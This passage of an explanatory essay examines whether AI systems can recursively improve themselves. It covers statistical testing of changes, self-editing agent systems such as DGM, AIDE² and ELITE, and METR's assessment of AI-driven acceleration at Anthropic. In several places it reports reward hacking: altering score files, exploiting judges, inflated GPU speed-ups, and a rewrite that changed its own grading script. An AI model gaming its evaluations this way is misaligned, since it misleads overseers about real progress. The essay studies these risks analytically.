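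Some of these proofs would be easy. If a change doubles the speed of a subroutine without altering its output, the benefit follows almost directly from the axioms. It is much harder to prove that a new mix of training text will make a language model better at research. The axioms would have to describe the text, the network and the future tasks well enough to derive how the trained model will behave, and nobody has such a description. We lack a suitable model of a complex learning system and a proof based on it. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) stresses that uncertainty itself is not the obstacle, because proofs can deal with probabilities.

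Finding the proof would also take too long, because the searcher starts out with the huge constant factors of universal search. The machine can rewrite its searcher to run faster, but it has to find the first useful proof with the slow version. Even with unlimited time, the machine may have to ignore some real improvements, because Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Schmidhuber acknowledged in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that no practical Gödel machine existed yet.

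Wu and colleagues replace the proof with statistical evidence. Their procedure fixes in advance a total risk, say 5%, of ever accepting a change that does not help, and divides it among the attempts. In one version, attempt *k* gets 5%/(*k*(*k* + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first attempt and about 0.05% for the tenth. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the search goes on. Because the shares shrink, later candidates need stronger evidence. When Wu and colleagues instead accepted any candidate that did better on eight sampled tasks, in a simulated search for better settings of a numerical program, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one useless or harmful change within 40 rounds.

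### How many tasks it takes to tell two systems apart

Suppose a system solves 60% of tasks. Its score on *n* independent tasks has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of √(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*). If two such systems each work on their own *n* tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.24 / *n*).

A common rule treats a difference as real if it is at least two standard errors. A one-point gain meets this rule only if the standard error is at most half a point, so *n* must be at least 0.48 / 0.005² = 19,200 tasks per system. Even then, a true gain of one point passes only about half the time, because chance lowers the measured gain as often as it raises it. Detecting the gain 80% of the time takes about 37,700 tasks per system, according to a formula in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

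At 2.1 million tokens per task, running 19,200 tasks would take about 40 billion tokens. Three such measurements would use nearly as many tokens as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

Fewer tasks are needed if both systems are given the same ones. Neither score can then be higher because of an easier set, and only the tasks on which the results differ affect the comparison. Two unrelated systems with 60% accuracy would differ on 48% of tasks, but real models tend to fail on the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to that of a single model's score, which is 0.24 here. That halves the number of tasks needed to about 9,600. If the candidate is a small edit that changes the result on only 5% of tasks, about 2,000 are enough.

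Repeating each task also reduces the error, because a model may solve a task on one try and fail on the next. Wang found that when both models face the same tasks, this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of tasks. Repetition helps when tasks are scarce, but for a fixed number of runs, new tasks reduce the error at least as much as repeats.

These figures assume that the tasks are independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, so reaching the same precision would take about nine times as many questions. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so at 60% accuracy, two systems that both attempt all of them must differ by more than ten points to meet the two-standard-error rule. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, reanalyses a public comparison of models and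 finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant.

Training methods are even harder to compare. Training usually starts from random weights and uses the data in random order, so the same method produces a somewhat different model each time. Wu and colleagues point out that evidence about one trained model does not establish that its training method is better. Showing that requires repeating the training, and each observation takes a full run.

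### Luck among many candidates

A search tests many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, but that score is often partly due to luck. Suppose 100 candidates each attempt 500 tasks, and all have a true success rate of 60%, the same as the current system. The standard error of each score is 2.2 points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will appear about 5.5 points better than it is.

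Luck gives the winner a smaller lead if the candidates' errors are correlated, as they are when variants of one system attempt the same tasks. If each pair of candidates gets different results on 10% of tasks, the winner's lead over the rest from luck averages about 2.5 points.

Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Small language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it outscored the current version on a fixed set of items. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 other items. The final score on the fixed set was 13 to 20 points too high when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. In the 16-item runs for sorting bank customers' questions, the score on the fixed set rose by an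 average of 12.5 points, while accuracy on the other items fell by 0.6 points.

After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were real improvements on the version they were meant to replace, depending on the model and the task. Larger test sets led to larger real gains in sorting questions by type, but not in school mathematics. Stricter rules for accepting changes did not improve whole runs, and one of them lost most of the available gain in question sorting. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused items at the end of a run removed the average exaggeration of the gain, although a single estimate was still off by about six points.

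### Errors that more tasks do not remove

Testing on fresh tasks corrects for luck but not for a flaw in the scoring rule. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 gets full marks through such a flaw, for example by altering the file that holds the scores. A search through 100 candidates has a 1% chance of finding one, and a search through 50,000 has a 99% chance. The search then keeps that candidate, because no other can score higher, and it gets full marks on fresh tasks too. More search therefore makes the problem worse unless the test also improves.

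Wu and colleagues put the scoring program and its data where the candidates can't reach them. This prevents tampering but doesn't stop a candidate from producing wrong answers that the scoring program accepts. Chen and colleagues found that models that train on their own grades learn to exploit their own judges.

A higher score can also come from extra attempts rather than a better design. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let three models revise their scaffolds over five rounds, using the results of Terminal-Bench's own tests. Average success on the first try rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. The original scaffold reached 82.0% when it made five independent attempts and kept any that passed, while the evolving scaffolds reached 79.0% over five attempts. In long games, however, revising the scaffold for each game beat repeated attempts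 by 80% on one benchmark and 11% on another, with the same budget.

Results from small models may not hold for large ones. For example, a small model might make errors on 40% of tasks with the old training recipe and 36% with a new one. If every tenfold increase in computation lowers the old recipe's error rate by 20% of its value and the new one's by 15%, the old recipe will be better after a hundredfold increase, with errors on 25.6% of tasks compared with 26.0%.

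| Computation | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 40.0% | 36.0% |
| 10 units | 32.0% | 30.6% |
| 100 units | 25.6% | 26.0% |
| 1,000 units | 20.5% | 22.1% |

A search that tested only the smallest models would choose the wrong recipe. Testing at two small sizes would show that the new recipe's lead is shrinking, but the lead at ten units is only 1.4 points, so measuring it takes thousands of tasks. Extrapolating from those two sizes also assumes that the trend continues.

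Someone still has to decide which tasks count and how much, because there is no agreed test of general ability. Testing only skill at AI research narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, since, as Vals AI notes, self-improvement "is not a single skill". Chen and colleagues add that choosing which questions are worth testing is a separate problem that a better scoring method does not solve.

### Can a model check its own work?

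A system that could judge its own answers would need fewer outside tests. It is plausible that a system could do this, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Researchers use the term *generation–verification gap* for the difference between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to produce them.

Suppose a model answers 40% of problems correctly and, when judging its own answers, accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 36 right and 12 wrong, so 75% of the accepted answers are right. Training on them can improve the model. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, only 40% of the accepted answers would be right, and the selection would add no information about which answers are correct.

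Models are not always better at checking answers than at generating them. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the size of this gap depends on the problem's difficulty and on the abilities of the models that generate and check. It also reports that a model may correct an error in text it is given but miss the same error in its own answer. Where the gap exists, it tends to shrink as models improve. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025), both abilities improve more slowly as the gap narrows, and the gap may never close completely.

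Wang and colleagues also tried scaffold revision without outside tests, so the models had to rely on their own judgment. The average score fell slightly, from 68.2% to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. With 89 tasks and two runs, even the larger drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the revisions helped.

### How much of the effort goes into testing

Zhang and colleagues measured how many tokens go to testing when agents improve themselves as they work. They ran six methods with two models on a series of programming tasks and on Terminal-Bench. The weights stayed fixed, but five of the methods could change the agent's notes, skills or scaffold between tasks. For the three methods that searched for better skills or scaffolds, testing took 74.8%, 78.1% and 93.6% of the tokens used for self-improvement. Including the tokens used on the tasks themselves, testing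 took roughly half to three-fifths of the total.

A much simpler method was at least as accurate as the three more elaborate ones in all four combinations of model and task series, and it used 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average. After every four tasks, the model used its failures to revise a short note to itself, and nobody tested the new note before the model used it. The accuracy results are less certain than the token savings because each accuracy figure comes from a single pass through the tasks. On Terminal-Bench with DeepSeek, for example, the simple method beat the best of the other three by one task.

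The return was probably poor partly because the tests, though resource-intensive, were still far too small. At least two of the three methods compared candidates on only two to four recent tasks. At 60% accuracy, a score on four tasks has a standard error of about 24 points, which makes it hard to tell good changes from bad ones. A longer series of tasks would also give a resource-intensive improvement more time to produce gains that justify the resources used. Zhang and colleagues did not test changes that require training a model, so their percentages do not apply to searches for new architectures or training data.

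### Would better judgment make better tests?

A defender of the search argument can reply that these problems shrink as systems improve. A system with better judgment would write more representative tasks, notice exploits, and discard weak candidates before testing them. If it cut the 100 candidates in the earlier example to ten, it would need only a tenth of the testing, and luck would add an average of 3.4 points to the winner's score instead of 5.5.

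There is some evidence that becoming more intelligent can be posed as a search problem. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) describes ELITE, a program that merges candidate agents by reading their code instead of comparing their scores on tasks. It reached 85.6% on a programming benchmark, close to the 86.7% and 88.3% of two programs that do compare scores, and was about nine times faster than the first and three times faster than the second. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that models with 12 billion or more weights make better use of their own feedback than small ones, and come closer to the results they would get with a perfect checker. But it finds no consensus on whether larger models are better suited to self-improvement overall. One model with four billion weights taught itself to do better on logic puzzles with two or three characters, but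 could not give useful feedback on puzzles with six to eight.

A model that gets better at solving problems does not necessarily get better at judging solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training a model to produce answers did not make it better at checking them, even on the same task, but training it to check answers improved both skills. Developers may therefore have to train judgment directly, which requires examples where a source other than the model has already established what is right.

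A new judge is itself a candidate, so choosing it requires a test. If a system replaces its own scoring rule and its scores go up, the new rule may just be more lenient. Chen and colleagues rank the available checks from formal proof checkers, the strongest, down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work. They find that the most convincing cases of self-improvement rely on the stronger checks. The reply is therefore most persuasive for proofs and programs, where an outside check can show that one judge is better than another. It has much less support for questions such as which architecture will do best at full size, because the only decisive way to check such a prediction is to do the training run that the prediction was supposed to replace.

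## What happened when programs searched for better versions of themselves?

Programs have been editing parts of themselves for more than 40 years. Nearly every experiment has measured whether the system got better at some task. Premise 4 of the search argument also requires the system to get better at improving itself, which only a few experiments have tested.

### AM and Eurisko

In the mid-1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, the Automated Mathematician. It started with elementary ideas about sets and used a fixed list of heuristics to invent concepts, look for examples of them and rate how interesting the concepts were. AM rediscovered multiplication and prime numbers, but after that the concepts it produced became less and less interesting. Lenat thought its heuristics suited sets better than numbers, and that it needed a way to find new heuristics.

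Lenat's next program, Eurisko, stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so one heuristic could alter another. In 1981 a fleet that Eurisko designed with his guidance won a national tournament of a space-war game. But Eurisko's improvements did not keep building on one another, and it stagnated too.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed much of AM's success to Lisp, the programming language in which it wrote each concept as a short program. Lisp is close to mathematics, so a small random change to one mathematical concept often produced another meaningful one. Heuristics were harder to express in Lisp, and small changes to them mostly produced nonsense.

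Eurisko also had no automatic test of its heuristics. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Schmidhuber pointed out in 1987 that Eurisko depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove heuristics that led nowhere.

### Agents that edit their own scaffolds

Language models made it much more practical for programs to edit themselves. Most recent experiments change only the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the base model.

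STOP, from 2023, starts with an "improver", a short program that takes code and a scoring rule and prompts a language model for better versions of the code. The improver then runs on its own code. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes how STOP chooses between the resulting improvers by estimating the quality of the programs each one produces. This directly tests skill at improving programs, which most later systems do not do. With GPT-4 the improvers got better over several rounds, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 they got worse.

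The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), from 2025, replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with benchmark scores. It begins with one coding agent, which consists of a base model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The agent goes into an archive, and then a loop starts:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
2. A hand-written procedure, which the agents cannot edit, examines the parent's code and past results and produces an instruction for a change.
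3. The parent carries out the instruction on a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the resulting child on a few coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. This makes the search less likely to get stuck.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which tests coding in several languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The base model stayed the same throughout.

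DGM's developers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Li and colleagues collect the published results:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full DGM | 50% | 38% |
| Greedy choice of parents | 39.7% | 30% |
| Same improver throughout | 39% | 28% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |

The "same improver" row is the most relevant to premise 4. When an unchanging agent made all the edits, the gain on SWE-bench was 19 points instead of 30. This suggests that DGM's later agents were better at editing than the first one. On Polyglot, however, the difference is 19 solved tasks against 14, which could easily be chance.

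Some of the full gain may also come from using more computation per task. DGM added more precise editing tools and a retry for empty patches, but it also added a step that drafts several patches and picks the best. The earlier Terminal-Bench comparison showed that several independent attempts with an unchanged scaffold can beat an evolved scaffold. A fair test would give the first agent as much computation per task as the evolved agent.

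DGM's branches do not share what they learn. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets two parents at a time read each other's code changes and task records before producing two children. Its best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a DGM-style system that produced a comparable number of agents. Both systems switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run, so the comparison is fair in that respect too, but the total rise from 20% to 71.0% combines a better scaffold with a better base model.

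### A better coder or a better improver?

Coding is a special case because the agent is itself software. DGM's benchmarks test whether an agent can edit software, so an agent that does better on them will probably be better at editing itself. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a system based on the same idea, in which a single agent does the tasks and edits itself.

Even in coding, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement, as they report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. Their system, HGM, therefore uses the scores of an agent's descendants to decide which lineages to continue.

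Selecting systems for success at a task produces better self-improvers only if the task draws on the same skills as editing their own code. Tasks other than coding may not, and *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of poetry. A system that evolved to write better poems would not thereby get better at editing its own code.

A *hyperagent* makes the improvement procedure editable as well. It is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the task and a meta agent that proposes changes to both parts, including itself. The archive works as it does in DGM. The base model, the tests and the rule for picking parents stay fixed.

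Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two tasks at once. In one, it had to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. In the other, it had to write a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. During the search, the reward function had to make the robot walk forward, but in the final test it had to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs.

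| System | Predicting decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, improver fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| DGM as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The first agent scored zero on paper decisions, where a coin toss would score about 0.5, because it did not give its answer in the required format. The rise to 0.710 therefore includes the gain from learning to use that format. On both tasks, hyperagents did significantly better than the versions with a fixed improver or no archive, but their lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant. The editable improver seems to have replaced the work of adapting the system to each task by hand, without clearly producing better results.

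In the coding experiment, hyperagents raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain comparable to DGM's. Making the improver editable had no obvious extra benefit here, where doing the task and editing the program already required the same skills.

The next experiment tested whether the improvers had become better at improving programs in general. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper decisions and robot rewards, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a program that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The best programs they produced had a median score of 0.630. The median was 0.0 for the original meta agent, given the same number of rounds, and for the meta agents from the hand-adapted DGM.

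They also transferred the two parts separately. The gain was 0.620 with only the evolved meta agent and 0.100 with only the evolved task agent, so most of what carried over was the ability to improve agents rather than skill at the earlier tasks. The evolved meta agents had acquired a record of scores across versions and a memory for notes about what had worked. One stored note, for example, listed version 55 as the most accurate at predicting decisions but too harsh, and version 64 as more balanced, with a suggestion to combine them.

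This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a system became better at improving. However, the format problem also affected mathematics grading, so part of the 0.630 came from getting past an obstacle that usually stopped the original improver. The comparison also gave both sides the same number of rounds but not necessarily the same amount of computation, and a test of recursive gain has to count computation.

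A longer experiment then let the improvers keep changing. Hyperagents that had already evolved on the earlier tasks got a faster start than those starting from scratch. After 200 rounds, they scored 0.640 in mathematics grading, compared with 0.610 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say their experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

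### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting a research agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system designed to make an agent better at work that resembles AI research. It has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent repeatedly edits a program to raise its score on a task, such as training a model, designing an algorithm or improving another agent's scaffold. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code. AIDE² then runs the new version on all the tasks and keeps it only if its average score on hidden data is higher than the current best.

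Every version gets the same dollar budget per task, which covers the model's tokens and running its programs. A version therefore cannot win by spending more, as it might in DGM. The inner agents all used Gemini 3 Flash, and the outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7.

In eight days without human intervention, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The first two improvements came within six attempts, and the other five took 79 more. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites.

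The gains carried over to four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the original tasks. An intermediate version beat the final one on two of them, so a higher score on the selection tasks did not always mean a better agent on other benchmarks.

The first agent always worked on its highest-scoring program and put its entire history into each prompt. The final agent alternated among five strategies, such as making cautious changes or rewriting aggressively, and used short summaries instead of the full history. Its prompts were about 7 times shorter on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others, which left money for more attempts. Another change added a rule meant to avoid choosing lucky high scores, but the rule never altered a choice when the researchers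 replayed it on the test runs.

The researchers also looked for *reward hacking*, in which an agent raises its measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The agents had to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. They could see how fast each program ran by itself, and the researchers then checked how much of the speed-up remained when the program became part of a real training run. The first agent's work counted as reward hacking in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent's in 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. The drop between the first and final agents is about nine cases, so its size is uncertain, but the direction is reassuring, and the selection process did not directly reward less hacking.

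One of the rewrites that was kept changed the scoring. A faulty script gave no score for a whole task if a single test case failed, and the agent added a patch that prevented this. The patch was a legitimate repair, but part of the higher grade may come from the corrected scoring. It also shows that an agent's code could affect how the agent is evaluated, so a less benign rewrite might inflate the grade.

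Throughout the eight days, the engineers' agent did the rewriting, not the agent being improved. Each accepted version became the starting point for the next. To find out whether the improved agent could do the rewriting better than the engineers' agent, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. The best agent from the first 50 steps drove the outer loop in three new runs, and the engineers' agent drove it in three others. All six runs started with the same agent to improve.

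The average final grades were 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The improved agent's runs approached their final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers consider three runs per agent too few to draw a conclusion. The test also doesn't show whether the improved agent rewrites agents better than its pared-down ancestor would, because the ancestor never ran the outer loop.

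### ELITE: improvement without running the tasks

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, the program mentioned earlier that chooses changes by reading code instead of comparing task scores. In each round, a language model examines the current agent's code and proposes seven separate improvements. ELITE builds each one as a working program. The model then compares the programs' code, decides which changes are compatible, and writes one new agent that combines them. Automatic checks confirm that this agent starts, can use its tools and follows the required format, but they do not measure how well it solves problems.

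The researchers kept the base model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fixed. They gave all three main methods the same starting agent and ran each method three times. DGM and HGM used results on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search, while ELITE did not. Afterwards, they tested the agents on those 60 tasks and on two other benchmarks.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
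| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE, one change per round, no merging | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| ELITE, choosing the best of seven by task score | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| ELITE without the automatic checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

DGM and HGM gained 27 and 28 points on the tasks used to guide their searches and almost nothing elsewhere. Similarly, choosing by task score within ELITE produced the highest score on SWE-bench Pro but a lower score than the starting agent's on Polyglot. Much of what these searches found was therefore specific to the tasks that guided them. This does not always happen. In DGM's original experiment, the best agent from the SWE-bench search also doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot.

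ELITE's gains were broader, but its headline gain of 25.6 points was much larger than its gains of 9.3 and 5.3 points on the other benchmarks. In one run that Ren and colleagues analysed, the first accepted update alone raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Six of the seven single changes in that round scored between 76.7% and 83.3% by themselves. Almost any reasonable edit seems to have fixed whatever was holding the starting agent back on these tasks, which may explain the larger gain.

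The next four accepted updates added only 5 points in total, and two made the agent worse, which is far from recursive gain. In a run with a different starting agent and Claude Opus 5.5, the gains were spread more evenly. The score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after one accepted update, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six. The agent also gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot, so ELITE can improve a well-established agent as well as a flawed one.

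Because ELITE avoided running candidates on tasks, its computing costs were about $8 per run, compared with $45 for DGM and $30 for HGM, which each tested candidates on tasks at least 800 times. But when ELITE relied on a model's judgment of code without even the basic automatic checks, it produced agents worse than the one it started with (last row of the table).

### Changes to the base model and its training

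A better scaffold can only make better use of the base model's existing capabilities. To improve further, a system has to change the model or its training process.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses the propose-and-test loop described earlier. Chen and colleagues list it among the systems whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. In one task, it looked for better ways to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models, and tested them by running time. The new method made that operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

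AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so a Gemini model helped speed up the training of its successors. This is a real feedback loop, but one round saved only 1% of the training time, and it would take 69 such savings in succession to halve it. Training the same model faster doesn't make AlphaEvolve any better at finding improvements unless Google uses the saved computation to train a better model.

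People can also train a model specifically to improve programs. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a 35-billion-weight model trained to draft, repair, improve and combine machine-learning programs, using results from running such programs. Training raised its medal rate on past machine-learning competitions from 39.39% to 60.61%, with the same scaffold and 12-hour limit per task. On a separate science benchmark, replacing the original model with the trained one raised the share of tasks on which the system matched the best known result from 50% to 70%. In another comparison on that benchmark, a better scaffold raised the share from 20% to 50% with the model unchanged. People designed the training, and the model did not train its own successor.

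In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model more direct control over its own weights. They let a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 read its weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems, and write code that changed the weights. They blocked all the usual training tools. The model could test an edit by answering the same problems with and without it, and could undo an edit that did not help.

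The model withdrew its edits in five of eight sessions and submitted them in the other three. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, which is a highly statistically significant gain with eight answers per problem. The edit made the same change to one setting in every layer of a certain type. It worked mainly by making the model less likely to keep writing until it reached the length limit. On one problem, the unedited model repeated the same sentence 549 times and never answered. A simpler remedy, such as a program that detects repetition and restarts the model, might also recover some of these answers.

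The three smaller versions of the model failed. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights. The largest version succeeded because it measured its internal activity, tested its guesses and dropped the bad ones. This fits the idea that self-editing depends on general skill at running experiments, though four sizes of one model are a small sample.

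In a second task, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model by overwriting a few rows of its weights with noise, which reduced its accuracy to zero. The undamaged model found the damaged part and restored the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. But it also changed 19 undamaged parts. Changing only the part it had identified as the worst would have restored accuracy to 55.0%. Finding this fault was easier than finding a new capability, because the damaged weights were hundreds of times larger than normal.

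Each of these sessions started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another. Accuracy rose over the eight sessions because later edits happened to be better, not because an improved model was making them.

In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), the edited model does write the next edit. In every generation, a 27-billion-weight model tries eight times to write a change to its own weights, again without training. The program scores each attempt on 500 hidden problems and keeps the best one if it beats the current model. Over five generations, the gains on those problems were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points.

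The total gain was 2.50 points, though picking the best of eight candidates each time probably inflated it. On 500 problems not used in the selection, accuracy rose by 1.45 points, from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The model that had edited itself still found improvements, but they were smaller than those the original model had found, and in the last generation none of its eight attempts helped.

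## How much do general models speed up the research that improves them?

In experiments such as AIDE², a program runs the whole loop without human help. At AI companies, researchers decide what to try, and general models write much of the code, run experiments and report the results. This work produces the next model, so any real help from the models contributes to self-improvement. It is hard to say how much they help, because nobody can rerun a year of research without them.

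The closest outside look at one company's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and it took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

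### Twice as fast on well-specified tasks

Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence comes from benchmark scores, combined in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's central result that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

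That interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. Other assumptions about task difficulty give values from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

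| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's description of its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 |

Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

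The Haiku figure is lower because METR also had data on newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three such models, whose training finished between July and October. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was one jump and no lasting change of pace, so the finding depends partly on systems that outsiders can't test.

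The answer also depends on the kind of task in the index. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. "Messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have sped up as much. But METR also saw evidence that the index had sometimes understated the growth in the models' real-world impact.

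### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that it had relied on this evidence but not what the evidence was, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

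Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", and promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks.

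METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in that version implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

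### Was AI the cause?

A company can speed up for many reasons, such as hiring more people or buying more computers. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's speedup. Anthropic may have kept using more computation every year, but that growth did not accelerate enough to explain the change.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, a number METR considers very uncertain. METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one person METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

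The 80% is AI's share of the *increase* in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would contribute 0.8 and the pace without it would be 1.2, so AI would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same share, that factor would be 1.2 if the pace rose to 1.3, and 2.1 if it rose to 3.

Staff told METR that AI mainly speeds up researchers' work and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that these would soon matter more. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. In terms of search, the models have made candidates faster to build, but people still choose most of them.

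At least part of the acceleration has other explanations. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that much of Anthropic's visible progress was catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's finding about training computation, since money also pays for staff, data and the computers that run experiments.

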